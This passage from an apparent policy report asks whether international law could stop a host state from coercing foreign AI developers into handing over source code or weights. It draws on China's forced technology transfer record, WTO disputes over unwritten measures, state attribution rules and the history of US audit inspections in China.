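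The US-China Business Council (2026), an association of around 270 American companies, surveyed 175 respondents in February and March 2026. Of the 79 who answered a question about selling to Chinese public buyers, 44% (about 35) reported non-public directives or secret documents that required the use of Chinese products, up 14 percentage points in a year. The figure covers both private instructions from officials and formal policies that China has not published. In one example, the agency that supervises state-owned companies told them to avoid American technology after the United States raised tariffs in 2025. These buyers were excluding foreign products, and the survey does not suggest that foreign companies could have gained access by handing over technology. Still, it indicates that unpublished conditions remain part of doing business in China 25 years after the country promised to enforce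 only published measures.

The Council asked a more direct question in a 2017 survey that USTR cited, and 19% of responding companies said they had received a request to transfer technology in the past year. Of those, a third said the request came from a central government body, and a quarter named a local government. These figures are better evidence of state involvement than the European ones because respondents identified who had asked, but they are weaker in one respect, since a company can turn down a request.

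### Force and consent

China denies the allegation. At a WTO meeting in May 2018, its ambassador, Zhang Xiangchen, said the American report had no "solid evidence" that the government had forced any company to transfer technology. A government paper the following year called the accusation "utterly unfounded". Zhang was right that USTR had no official document containing such a demand. But if officials made their demands orally, there would be no such document, so its absence does little to show which side is telling the truth.

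Alan Sykes, an American scholar of trade law and economics, raises a different objection, arguing that many transfers that critics call forced are consensual bargains. A company weighs what it will earn in China against what it will lose by strengthening a competitor, and it can walk away. Suppose a company expects a profit of 100 from the Chinese market, a licence fee of 10 for its technology, and a loss of 60 from the new competition. It gains 50 by accepting, so it would agree without being threatened.

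The payments in this example are realistic. Qin points out that the foreign partner normally receives shares or licence fees for its technology, and that by one estimate only three countries paid more than China for foreign intellectual property in 2016. It is therefore a mistake to treat every transfer as theft.

But consent does not settle whether China kept its promise. Section 7.3 forbids authorities to make approval depend on technology transfer, even if the company consents. In the example above, the company would have earned 100 if China had let it in without conditions, so the promise should have protected the 50 that it gave up. Sykes's argument is more persuasive about joint ventures in industries that China never promised to open, and about companies that have not yet invested. Once a company has spent a large sum on a factory that it cannot move, leaving costs it much more, and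 officials can ask for more than the company would have agreed to at the start.

Companies can also accept terms that hurt them as a group. When China wanted high-speed trains, its railway ministry invited foreign manufacturers to bid and required them to form joint ventures with two state-owned firms and transfer technology. Siemens, Alstom, Bombardier and Kawasaki all competed. They might have done better if all had refused, but each risked losing the world's largest railway market to another bidder. Within about a decade, according to Qin, Chinese industry had mastered and improved the technology and become the biggest player in the world market. The ministry was the only customer, and it made the demand openly as a condition of the tender.

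Carmakers protected their technology better. China required them to share ownership equally with local firms, and every major manufacturer agreed. Gunter reports that most accepted some transfer but kept production of their most advanced parts abroad, so Chinese companies might be able to build 80% of a BMW but not the whole car. In 2019 Qin wrote that China had no well-known car brand of its own. Since then, Chinese electric cars have come to sell around the world, but China did not get them simply by taking over its partners' petrol engine technology.

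### Attempts to repair the promise

The United States filed WTO complaint DS542 the day after USTR published its findings. The complaint challenged China's published licensing rules, which made a foreign licensor liable if its technology infringed someone else's rights and allowed a joint venture to keep using the technology after the contract ended. It did not mention oral demands or section 7.3. China repealed the main provisions in March 2019. The panel suspended its work that June at the request of the United States, and its authority lapsed two years later without a ruling.

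The European Union's complaint, DS549, filed in June 2018, went further. Brum (2019), in *Technology Transfer and China's WTO Commitments*, summarises the original claim as discrimination against foreign companies, including heavier obligations on them when they brought technology into China. In December the EU added claims that China approved investments in electric cars and crop seeds on condition that companies met performance requirements, which brought section 7.3 into the case. The EU never asked for a panel, so no judge has examined the evidence.

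There are two explanations for why the United States did not sue over oral pressure. In the South China Morning Post's *Why the US-China dispute is about so much more*, Craig Allen, the president of the US-China Business Council, said USTR felt that WTO rules did not cover technology transfer clearly enough. Qin attributes the decision to the difficulty of proof. Each explanation fits part of the problem. WTO rules barely cover technology that changes hands in a joint venture, but they clearly forbid Chinese officials to make investment approval depend on it. Qin regrets that Washington did not try, since WTO complainants have won cases about unwritten conduct by relying mainly on surveys and press reports, and China had generally complied with rulings against it. Brum expected several claims to succeed but thought they would bring only partial reform, because full compliance would mean changing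 the basic structure of the Chinese government.

China then changed its own law. Article 22 of the Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, forbids government bodies to force technology transfer by administrative means. Qin calls this the first mention of forced transfer in Chinese legislation and reads it as a concession in the trade war, because Beijing had never admitted to the practice. Other articles prohibit officials from leaking trade secrets that companies give them. The law also ended case-by-case approval for foreign investment outside a "negative list", which had 40 entries in 2019. This may matter more than Article 22, because officials can't attach conditions to approvals they no longer issue. But Gunter notes that any foreign investment above $1 billion still needed approval from the national planning agency, even in industries that were formally open. Article 22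 also doesn't obviously cover a local partner who asks for technology after being privately prompted by an official.

The Phase One agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020, addressed the problem most directly. It bars both governments from requiring or pressuring companies, formally or informally, to transfer technology as a condition of market access, a licence or some other advantage. It has no neutral tribunal. If talks between officials and then ministers fail, the complaining government can decide for itself to impose a penalty. If the other side thinks the penalty is in bad faith, its only remedy is to leave the agreement. The complaining government therefore doesn't have to prove its case to a tribunal, but an innocent government has no judge to appeal to. In a 2024 review, USTR, again judging its own case, concluded that China had changed some measures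 but still kept many of the practices USTR had complained about in 2018.

EU negotiators obtained similar wording in the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment, which they concluded with China in December 2020. Under it, neither side may "directly or indirectly require, force, pressure or otherwise interfere with" technology transfer between companies. The European Parliament froze ratification in 2021, after China imposed sanctions on some of its members, and the agreement has never taken effect. Gunter doubted that the clause would have worked better than the WTO promise or the Foreign Investment Law.

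His main evidence is the Chamber's 16%, which did not change after the new law took effect. This is weak evidence because a year is a short time for a law to change how local officials behave, that year was the first of the pandemic, and some respondents may have had older transfers in mind. His evidence from particular industries is stronger. Foreign chemical companies, which the planning agency had repeatedly pushed into joint ventures, kept their most advanced production out of China. Beijing eventually allowed them to build such plants without a partner, and companies including BASF and ExxonMobil then invested billions. China also lifted its joint-venture rule for electric cars in 2018, for commercial vehicles in 2020 and for other passenger cars in 2022.

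Gunter concludes that forced transfer is a problem of market access, and that it will last as long as officials control who may invest and with whom. Evidence from the chemical and car industries supports this, although China may have relaxed its rules there partly because it needed the technology less or the investment more. The fixes that had visible results all changed written rules. China repealed the licensing rules behind DS542 and removed ownership limits, and anyone could check that it had. There is much less evidence that banning pressure reduced it.

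### Source code and weights

The Chinese case applies most directly where a foreign developer trains models in a host state that wants its technology. It has little relevance to an American company training in the United States or a Chinese company training in China, because the company has no foreign secrets for the government to extract. China's bargaining power also came from the size of its market, whereas a state that hosts data centres mainly offers electricity, land and permits. A developer can find those elsewhere until it has built its data centre.

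Where the comparison does apply, an AI developer would be in a worse position than the carmakers. The carmakers could send an older engine to China and keep the newest one at home, but an auditor needs access to the model being assessed, including its weights if the audit covers them. A car company that receives blueprints must still learn to build the car, and Chinese industry took years to master high-speed trains, whereas a recipient of a model's weights who had suitable chips could run the model within days. The weights of Llama 3 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive.

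Confidential surveys would also be less useful. The European Chamber's survey had 532 respondents, so a company that reported pressure would be hard to identify. If only four foreign developers conduct large training runs in a host state and one reports pressure, officials have only four companies to suspect, and the developers will know this when they decide how to answer.

The greatest difference is that section 7.3 barred officials from asking for technology, whereas an audit agreement would give auditors a right to ask for it. When a Chinese agency allegedly wanted source code for a product licence, the company could argue that the agency did not need it. But an AI auditor may have a proper reason to request source code and weights. A dispute would then be about narrower questions, such as whether the auditors needed a full copy, who else was present, and why a local firm released a similar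 model months later. Some trade agreements already restrict when governments may demand source code, but a developer would still have to show that a lawful request had been used to pass its model to a competitor.

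## Can international law reach a condition that nobody wrote down?

Trade tribunals have ruled against governments over conduct that no law or regulation set out. Complainants won such disputes over Japanese microchips (1988), Argentine imports (2015) and Chinese patent litigation (2025), but lost one over photographic film in Japan (1998). In the cases they won, the pressure affected several companies, and the government's own officials or courts had left evidence of it. A demand that one official makes once, in a private meeting, is much harder to challenge.

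### What a complainant must prove

Trade lawyers use the term "unwritten measure" for state conduct that no legal text sets out. The main test comes from *Argentina* (2015), a ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels. Any act or omission of a state can be a measure. The complainant must always show precisely what the conduct is, that it is attributable to the state, and that it breaches a treaty duty.

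A complainant can challenge an unwritten demand without producing its exact words. The panel in the Argentine case thought it was enough to understand clearly the parts of the measure and how they worked, and warned that requiring extreme detail would make unwritten measures almost impossible to challenge. "The ministry pressures foreign developers" would be too vague, but "the ministry withholds power permits from foreign developers until they give their source code to a local firm" would probably be specific enough.

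What else the complainant must prove depends on how it describes the conduct. If it alleges an unwritten rule, it must show that the rule applies generally and will apply in future. If it alleges "ongoing conduct", it must show that officials have acted this way repeatedly and are likely to continue. It can also challenge a single incident, but then it needs good evidence of that incident and can't use other companies' experiences to make up for missing evidence.

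The complainant must first offer enough evidence to raise a presumption that its claim is true, and the other government must then rebut it. Panels may consider any kind of evidence. Qin cites research suggesting that they ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

### When a private firm makes the demand

The general rules on attribution are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for the conduct of its ministries, courts and local authorities. It is also responsible when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders, as long as they act in their official capacity. In 1929, two Mexican officers had demanded money from a French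 citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and shot him when he did not pay, and a claims commission held Mexico responsible. Nobody had ordered the officers to do this, but Mexico was responsible because they had used their rank and their barracks.

A state is not normally responsible for what companies do, even companies it owns. The main exception is a company that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua, but that this alone did not make it responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. By the same reasoning, a local partner firm's demand for source code would not count as an act of the state just because a ministry owns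 a stake in the firm or is obviously pleased when it gets the code. It would count if the ministry had told the firm to ask for the code.

The complainant can avoid this difficulty if an official was also involved. When an official tells a developer that its permit depends on a deal with the partner, that statement is an act of the state, whoever controls the partner. Qin makes a similar distinction for China, where attribution is straightforward if an agency asks for the technology and contested if only the joint-venture partner does. Trade tribunals have also developed a somewhat easier test for private conduct that follows government advice.

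### Japan's advice to its chip makers

In September 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to monitor the prices of its chip exports so that Japanese firms would not sell below cost in other countries. The trade ministry, MITI, asked the firms not to make such sales, though no law prohibited them. The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, complained under the GATT, which forbids most restrictions on exports other than duties. Japan replied that its requests were not binding and that the companies had limited exports in their own interest.

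The GATT panel pointed out that the prohibition covers "measures", whatever their legal status. It accepted that not every government request is a measure. A request counts if there are reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives or disincentives to comply, and if the restriction essentially depends on government action. When both conditions are met, the request differs from a binding order only in form.

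Japan met both conditions. Exporters had to report their prices or face a fine or up to six months' penal servitude, so they knew that MITI could identify anyone who sold below cost. MITI also used forecasts of supply and demand to press manufacturers to produce less. Until it tightened these controls in early 1987, companies had gone on producing and selling more, which suggested that they would not have held back on their own. The most damaging evidence was Japan's own paper for Washington in April 1987, which reported that it had used "administrative guidance to achieve production cut-backs". Administrative guidance is the Japanese term for official advice that companies are expected to follow. Yet Japan had told another audience that this advice had no force.

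The panel's finding on delay is even more relevant to permits. Export licences had taken up to three months while officials examined prices. Japan said the delays were purely administrative and that it had never refused a licence over pricing. The panel still found that the delays were a restriction, comparing them with an earlier case in which a licence issued on the fifth working day counted as automatic. If a treaty forbids restrictions and the tribunal has a normal approval time for comparison, a complainant may therefore be able to win a case about a slow approval without proving that the delay was deliberate.

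The Community lost its other main claim, that Japan favoured American chips when it opened its own market. It argued that Japanese buyers might sense that the government expected them to prefer American products. The panel called this conjecture, and Japan's statistics showed faster growth in sales from other foreign countries. Japan later complied with the ruling on exports. According to Raghavan's *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (1989), Japan announced that it would collect price information only after the chips were exported.

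### Film and lost benefits

Ten years later the United States lost a broader case against Japan. It argued that the Japanese government had shaped the country's distribution system over decades in ways that kept foreign photographic film out of shops. Most of its argument was a non-violation complaint, in which a state alleges that another state's measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably expect from an agreement, even though the measure breaks no rule. For example, a country might cut its tariff on film and then give its own film makers a subsidy that cancels the advantage to foreign makers. Even if the subsidy is legal, the other country has lost the benefit it negotiated.

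The complainant has to show, with detailed justification, that the government is applying a measure, that the complainant legitimately expected some benefit, and that the measure has damaged that benefit. The WTO panel called the remedy exceptional and counted only eight earlier cases in almost 50 years that had considered such a claim in substance.

The panel defined "measure" broadly. Even a non-binding policy statement might count in a country where business and government cooperate closely, it thought, and private conduct might count if the government was sufficiently involved. It still rejected every American claim. Many of the 16 measures were old, it was not always clear whether they still applied, and on paper many treated foreign and Japanese film alike. The United States also had to show that government measures had made the market hard to enter, not just that it was hard to enter.

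The United States separately alleged that Japanese authorities were enforcing the law through unpublished guidance, although trade rules require governments to publish administrative rulings "of general application". The panel agreed that the vast majority of enforcement actions under one law were unpublished. It acknowledged that unpublished rulings are hard to cite, but it wanted at least one example of a policy that had changed in secret.

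The United States had better evidence about large shops. Japan had formally stopped requiring them to explain their plans to local competitors before applying to open or expand. The United States read a 1995 survey by a Japanese government agency as showing that nine of the 12 regional and local authorities examined still required or urged such explanations. The panel called the evidence "anecdotal" and found no proof of a general ruling. It also held that the duty to publish does not cover a ruling addressed to a specific company. A similar clause in an AI treaty would therefore probably not cover an oral demand to one developer.

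A complainant must also have had a legitimate expectation of the benefit it lost, and it had none if, when it made the deal, it could have foreseen the conduct it now complains about. If a host state was already known for asking foreign companies for technology when it joined an AI treaty, it could reply that the other parties should have expected the requests to continue.

### Argentina's deals with importers

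From at least 2009, Argentina made companies accept one or more of five requirements before they could import goods or receive certain benefits: export as much as they imported, use more local parts, import less, invest in the country, or keep their profits there. To meet the export requirement, for example, a car importer might have to export peanuts. No law contained these requirements. According to Conconi and Schepel (2017), officials in the *Argentina–Import Measures* dispute generally made their demands orally, in face-to-face meetings. Japan, which complained together with the EU and the United States, cited a report that the trade secretary had once put a handgun on the conference table.

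After the meetings, companies usually confirmed their commitments in letters or signed agreements, but the panel never saw these documents. It asked Argentina for them, and Argentina refused without denying that it had them. The EU did not deny having some either, but the companies would not let it hand them over because they feared retaliation. The complainants offered statements from notaries who had seen some of the agreements. The panel designed a procedure for using a notary in Geneva, but it was never carried out.

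The panel relied instead on press reports, government websites, company statements and letters from companies to officials. These were plentiful because Argentine leaders were proud of the policy, which they called "managed trade". USTR's *Appellee Submission of the United States of America* (2014) cites numerous press quotations in which top officials praised their own ability to extract concessions. The trade secretary said in an interview that the policy would continue, on the president's instructions. The panel also drew adverse inferences from Argentina's refusal to produce the agreements, and the Appellate Body later confirmed that panels may do this.

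Argentina did not dispute that the requirements were attributable to it, but argued that the evidence showed, at most, isolated dealings with a few companies. The panel rejected this argument because the demands covered many industries, from food to medicines, and served a policy that the president and ministers had announced. The Appellate Body agreed that the requirements operated as a single measure and broke the rule against import restrictions.

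Conconi and Schepel agree that Argentina's restrictions were illegal but call part of the appellate reasoning "pure sophistry". The Appellate Body looked for a measure whose content differed both from the general policy and from each separate demand. Conconi and Schepel would require only a deliberate policy and evidence that officials applied it, a test that future complainants could meet more easily. They also found that the requirements had no apparent effect on Argentina's total imports but cost foreign companies, importers and consumers a great deal. Statistics on a country's total data-centre construction could likewise look normal while officials were extracting technology from the companies that built there.

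### China's court policy

In February 2022 the EU complained about anti-suit injunctions that Chinese courts had issued against owners of standard-essential patents. Such injunctions forbid a party to pursue a case in another country, and the patents cover technology that a product needs to meet a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones. The EU alleged that the injunctions followed an unwritten policy.

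According to a USTR submission to the WTO panel, the EU's evidence included five injunctions, plus reports and statements in which central bodies had promoted the practice. The panel found that the EU had proved the precise content of the policy and that it was a rule of general and prospective application. Five cases were enough when the country's top court and other central bodies had publicly endorsed the approach, but five private conversations would be much weaker evidence.

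According to JD Supra's *EU v China*, the panel accepted that the policy existed but rejected all the EU's other allegations except one about transparency. The EU appealed, and in July 2025 the arbitrators largely reversed the result. Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* (2025) explains that they relied on a duty in the WTO's intellectual property agreement to "give effect" to its provisions. In their view, a state must do this without frustrating other members' systems for protecting and enforcing intellectual property.

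This reading could help anyone trying to stop informal obstruction, because a government can frustrate a treaty without breaking any of its specific rules. But it also makes it harder for governments to know what they have agreed to. South Centre's *WTO Arbitration on China's Standard Patents Policy Threatens TRIPS Balance* (2026) criticises the award as a significant departure from earlier interpretations and a threat to national autonomy. Governments that share this concern would probably resist similar wording in an AI treaty.

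### Why winning may not be enough

The EU waited 41 months from its complaint against China to the award. In the Argentine case, it waited 32 months from its complaint in May 2012 to the Appellate Body's ruling. Argentina then had until the end of 2015 to comply, and a newly elected government abolished the import declaration system that December. An AI developer could have trained several generations of models, or withdrawn from the country, while waiting that long for a ruling.

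WTO remedies also apply only to future conduct. A losing government has to bring its conduct into line with the rules, but it owes nothing for harm already done. If it does not comply, the winner may eventually get permission to retaliate, for example with tariffs. After a successful non-violation complaint, the loser does not even have to withdraw the measure. Panels rarely rule on measures that ended before the case began. A host state could therefore take the source code, grant the permit and leave a tribunal with nothing to correct, while the local partner keeps what it learned from the code.

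It is also hard to confirm that a government has withdrawn something it never published. China told the WTO that its Supreme People's Court had withdrawn the injunction policy in a notice of 23 September 2025, well within the 90-day deadline given in Rouse's *Chinese SEP Practices Under WTO Challenge*. ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy 'to the extent that it ever existed'* (2026) reports that the court did not acknowledge ever having such a policy. The European Commission said that the notice was accessible from abroad, but China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reports that a search in April 2026 did not find it. The article also reports no known new Chinese injunctions of this kind since the ruling, which is better evidence of compliance than the notice. Courts issue injunctions to parties who can report them, though, while an official who keeps making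 private demands leaves much less evidence.

Some complainants can no longer get a final ruling. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to it anyway. The EU could get its award against China because both had joined a substitute arrangement for appeals. World Trade Scanner's *EU Partial Victory in Arbitrators Award in EU-China* (2025) lists 30 members of the arrangement as of July 2025, including Japan and Britain but not the United States. The United States and China therefore have no working appeal procedure between them unless they agree on one.

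A government can also invoke national security. The GATT lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations. A panel held in 2019 that tribunals may check whether such circumstances exist. The United States maintains that each state decides this for itself, and when panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, it appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members. The GATT also lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its essential security interests. In an AI treaty, the same wording would give a host state an excuse to withhold both its declarations and the permit files a tribunal might want to see.

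Finally, only governments can bring WTO cases, and they depend on companies for evidence. In the Argentine case, companies withheld their documents even though three of the world's largest economies were suing on their behalf. The complainants won without the documents because so many companies were affected and Argentine officials talked so freely. Complainants would have neither advantage if the country had only four foreign AI developers and its ministry was discreet.

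### The power-permit case before a tribunal

In the hypothetical case, an official told a developer's local manager that the company would get more electricity only if it gave a local partner the source code for its model. Suppose the AI treaty has a tribunal that applies the tests above, and the developer's home state brings the case.

| What the home state must show | Facts that would help it | Facts that would help the host state |
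|---|---|---|
| The demand existed and had a precise content | An email written straight after the meeting; similar accounts from other developers; a permit issued days after the company signed the licence | Only the manager's memory; grid records that show a real shortage; local applicants who waited just as long |
| It is attributable to the state | The official handled the application and used the permit as leverage | The partner asked by itself, or the official was acting as a private investor with no influence over the permit |
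| It breached a duty | A treaty clause that forbids such demands; a demand that the company keep auditors out | Duties only to declare training runs and admit auditors, both of which the host state performed |

The timing of the permit could be the best evidence. Suppose the ministry rejects the application in March because the grid is full, the company signs the licence in June, and the permit arrives a week later although nobody has built a new power line. The home state could then establish a presumption without a recording, and the host state would have to explain where the electricity came from. If it refused to produce its grid records, the tribunal could draw an adverse inference, as the Argentine panel did. But if the company never gives in, there is no such sequence, and the home state has a much weaker case.

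The official's conduct would probably be attributable to the host state even if he was acting for private gain and without the ministry's knowledge, because he used a power that only his office gave him, as the Mexican officers did. The home state would have a much weaker case if he had stayed silent and left the partner to make the demand, because it would then need evidence of an instruction, such as messages between the ministry and the firm.

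The home state would probably lose a claim that the host state had breached the treaty, even with a recording of the meeting. The treaty in the example requires the host state to declare large training runs and admit auditors. The host state has admitted the auditors, and demanding source code does not make its declaration false. A specific ban on such demands, like the one China accepted in section 7.3 of its accession protocol, would solve this problem. Without one, the home state would have to argue that the host state was not performing the treaty in good faith, or was frustrating it in the way the arbitrators described in the Chinese case. It would need to connect the demand to the audit or the declaration, for instance by showing that the demand led the developer to move its training run out of the auditors' reach. The host state would answer that the developer chose to move it.

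The result would be reversed if the official had said that the permit depended on keeping the auditors out of one building. That condition would have conflicted with a duty that the treaty does contain, and the home state would need only to prove that he said it.

The developer might do better under a different treaty. Qin notes that the North American Free Trade Agreement was the first treaty to forbid governments from requiring technology transfer from foreign investors, and that many later trade and investment agreements contain similar bans. Investment treaties often let a company sue the host state directly for past losses. But the developer would have to identify itself in the claim while it still had permits to renew, and compensation would not give the auditors access to the model.

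### If the treaty has no tribunal

The host state's duties and the rules on attribution would be the same without a tribunal. A state that breaks a treaty must still stop the breach and repair the damage. But the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so in most disputes each government would judge for itself what had happened in the permit office.

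A government that believes it has been wronged may take countermeasures, suspending some of its own duties towards the offender until the offender complies. Countermeasures must be proportionate, and a government that takes them after misreading the facts is itself in breach. If a breach is serious enough to affect the treaty's central purpose, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty. They would find this hard to justify over one demand for source code, and they might not want to lose the host state's declarations.

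The home state would be freer to act on intelligence reports or on what developers told it in confidence, because it would not have to show any of it to the host state. Companies might be more willing to speak, since they would not have to testify. In the earlier model, q would become the chance of convincing enough other governments to impose a penalty, rather than the chance of convincing a panel. Those governments would weigh the evidence alongside their alliances and their trade with the host state, so a powerful host state might escape any penalty even when the evidence was good. An honest host state with an overloaded grid would be worse off, since it would have no judge to show its records to.

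## What happened when states promised to admit outside auditors and inspectors?

Two American inspection programmes work without a tribunal. One covers accounting firms in China, and the other covers technology that Chinese buyers have imported from the United States. In both, a US agency decides for itself whether it has had enough access. If it hasn't, the agency can cut companies off from American investors or suppliers, even if the companies wanted the inspection. International inspectors of chemical plants and nuclear sites can't do that, and instead report to boards of member states, which vote on how to respond.

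Host states have limited all four kinds of inspection, though seldom through informal conditions like the one in the power-permit case. They often refused openly or used public exceptions in the agreement or national law. Unwritten pressure is harder to find, partly because an official who never schedules a visit leaves little evidence.

### Chinese audit firms and the delisting law

A company that sells shares in the United States must publish accounts that an independent accounting firm has audited. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002, inspects these accounting firms wherever they are based. Its inspectors read the auditors' work papers, which record what the auditors checked and found, and interview the staff who did the work. By 2013 about 47 firms in China had registered with the PCAOB, which made them subject to its inspections.

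The Chinese authorities did not allow the inspections. According to The Accountant, Chinese law required companies to keep records of business done in China inside the country, and laws on state secrets limited foreigners' access to work papers. The firms could not obey both countries' laws. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of five international accounting networks for withholding work papers. Four of the affiliates paid $500,000 each to settle it in 2015, but regular inspections still did not begin.

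US and Chinese regulators signed a memorandum in May 2013, which the PCAOB (2013), the US audit regulator, welcomed as "an important step". It covered only documents for investigations, and the PCAOB hoped to negotiate regular inspections later. China's securities regulator could also withhold documents containing "sensitive information", and it decided case by case what was sensitive, according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU Entered Into Between US PCAOB and Chinese Regulators*. The PCAOB later added a note to its announcement saying that China had not cooperated enough for the PCAOB to get documents and testimony in time.

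PKF, a Hong Kong partnership, cited the memorandum when it refused the PCAOB's demands for testimony about its audits of a China-based company. According to a PCAOB release on Webb-site, the firm argued in part that American investigators now had to go through the Chinese authorities. The PCAOB treated the refusal as a failure to cooperate. An AI agreement that sends auditors' requests through a ministry could give developers the same excuse.

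In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) reported that Chinese authorities insisted on a cooperative agreement before inspectors could see work papers, then took positions that kept the two sides from completing such an agreement or fully carrying it out. The secrecy laws amounted to an open refusal, and the memorandum allowed China to withhold sensitive papers. The long negotiation was closer to informal obstruction, because Chinese officials could use it to keep American inspectors out for years without explicitly refusing them access.

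Congress had responded in 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act barred companies from trading on US markets if a foreign authority's position prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting their audit firms for three years in a row. In 2021 the PCAOB found for the first time that a foreign authority's position was preventing full inspections. The finding covered the registered audit firms based in mainland China and Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 of those firms had signed audit reports for 191 listed companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion.

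The Act avoided most of the problems of proof that complainants face before trade tribunals. The PCAOB only had to find that it lacked complete access because of a foreign authority's position. It did not have to show that an official meant to obstruct it, or what anyone had said in a private meeting, and no Chinese or neutral judge reviewed its finding. In the earlier model of obstruction, the chance of proving the government responsible, q, was now close to 1. The loss that followed, L, was access to American investors for nearly 200 companies.

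### Did the access last?

Chinese regulators signed an access agreement on 26 August 2022. According to the PCAOB (2022), the agreement had to meet three requirements: the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to examine, its inspectors would see complete work papers and keep whatever information they needed, and they could question anyone who had worked on an audit.

The PCAOB then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had blocked before, such as those of large state-owned companies. They started with five audits, then added two in which the firm had done part of the work for another auditor, and an eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day. The additions were a good test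 of access, because a host state that had prepared a few clean files in advance would have wanted to stop them. The PCAOB reported that the Chinese authorities had no say in its choices, withheld nothing, and met both deadlines for handing over documents. In December it withdrew its finding of obstruction.

The PCAOB was judging an agreement it had negotiated itself, and because its inspectors worked in Hong Kong, the test could not show how freely they would work on the mainland. Two weeks before the signing, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. American inspectors would have no right to see the papers from those companies' later audits. The threat of delisting may therefore have given inspectors access to most of the files while encouraging a few of the most sensitive companies to leave the exchange.

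In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious problems in seven of the eight audits it had inspected. In all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its conclusions. *Audits With Deficiencies Rose for Second Year In a Row* gives an expected rate of about 40% for such failures across all the audits the PCAOB inspected in 2022. If each Chinese audit had carried the same 40% risk, seven or more of the eight would have failed by chance less than 1% of the time. The eight were not a random sample, though, and the PCAOB said that other countries' first inspections had produced similar results. The failures are fairly good evidence that access was real, since inspectors who saw only carefully prepared files would probably have found fewer faults.

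Access continued after the first year. The two firms in the 2022 test audited 40%, by market share, of the US-listed companies that used mainland or Hong Kong auditors, and the PCAOB expected its inspections to cover firms with 99% by the end of 2023. In November 2023 it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. *Financial Statement Auditors*, a September 2025 speech by a PCAOB board member, described a fourth year of inspections and critical findings at every firm. The PCAOB (2026) also published a report, dated January 2026, on KPMG's Hong Kong firm.

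But many companies had changed their auditors. According to the 2025 speech, about 70 mainland companies had sold shares in the United States for the first time that year, and most of them used audit firms outside China. In Accounting Today's *Latest push by Chinese firms to avoid U.S. delistings falls short*, an analyst called earlier such switches a potential "gray-area workaround". The PCAOB replied that a foreign firm with a Chinese client must still cooperate with its inspections. The foreign firm may be easier to reach, but its client's records and employees are still in China. The PCAOB said it would watch these audits closely.

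The new SEC chair, Paul Atkins, told senators in February 2026 that members of the PCAOB's new board would examine how much access inspectors really had. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) described this as a response to suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement. Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* reported that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the board. Neither report gives an example of a blocked inspection.

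In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days on the mainland, watching his inspectors work in Shanghai and meeting senior regulators in Beijing. It was the first such visit by a PCAOB head, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, reported that the Americans had said they would not lower their standards in China, and that continued full access was still the key to cooperation. A chairman on an official visit will probably not see the worst cases. Still, American inspectors were working on the mainland four years after an agreement that followed nearly a decade of failed cooperation.

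The threat of a trading ban has stayed in place. In December 2022, just after the PCAOB withdrew its finding, Congress cut the waiting period before a ban from three years to two. The PCAOB must also reconsider at least once a year whether to make a new finding, according to its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. This gives China a reason to keep cooperating, but it also means nobody knows whether the access would survive without the threat.

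### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare chemicals and plants that could be used to make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations with routine inspections. Industrial plants that handle some of the more dangerous chemicals get 48 hours' notice. Inspectors compare each plant with its declaration and look for signs of banned substances.

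Under the treaty, any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which can take place anywhere in the accused state, including at sites it never declared. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and the accused state must let the inspectors in. Within limits set by the treaty, that state may cover equipment, put away papers or restrict which rooms the inspectors enter, a procedure known as managed access. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

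No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever asked for a challenge inspection. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* attributes this to politics, saying that members do not request these inspections when a great power backs the suspected state. Syria fits this explanation. OPCW investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons several times after Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and Russia defended the Syrian government throughout.

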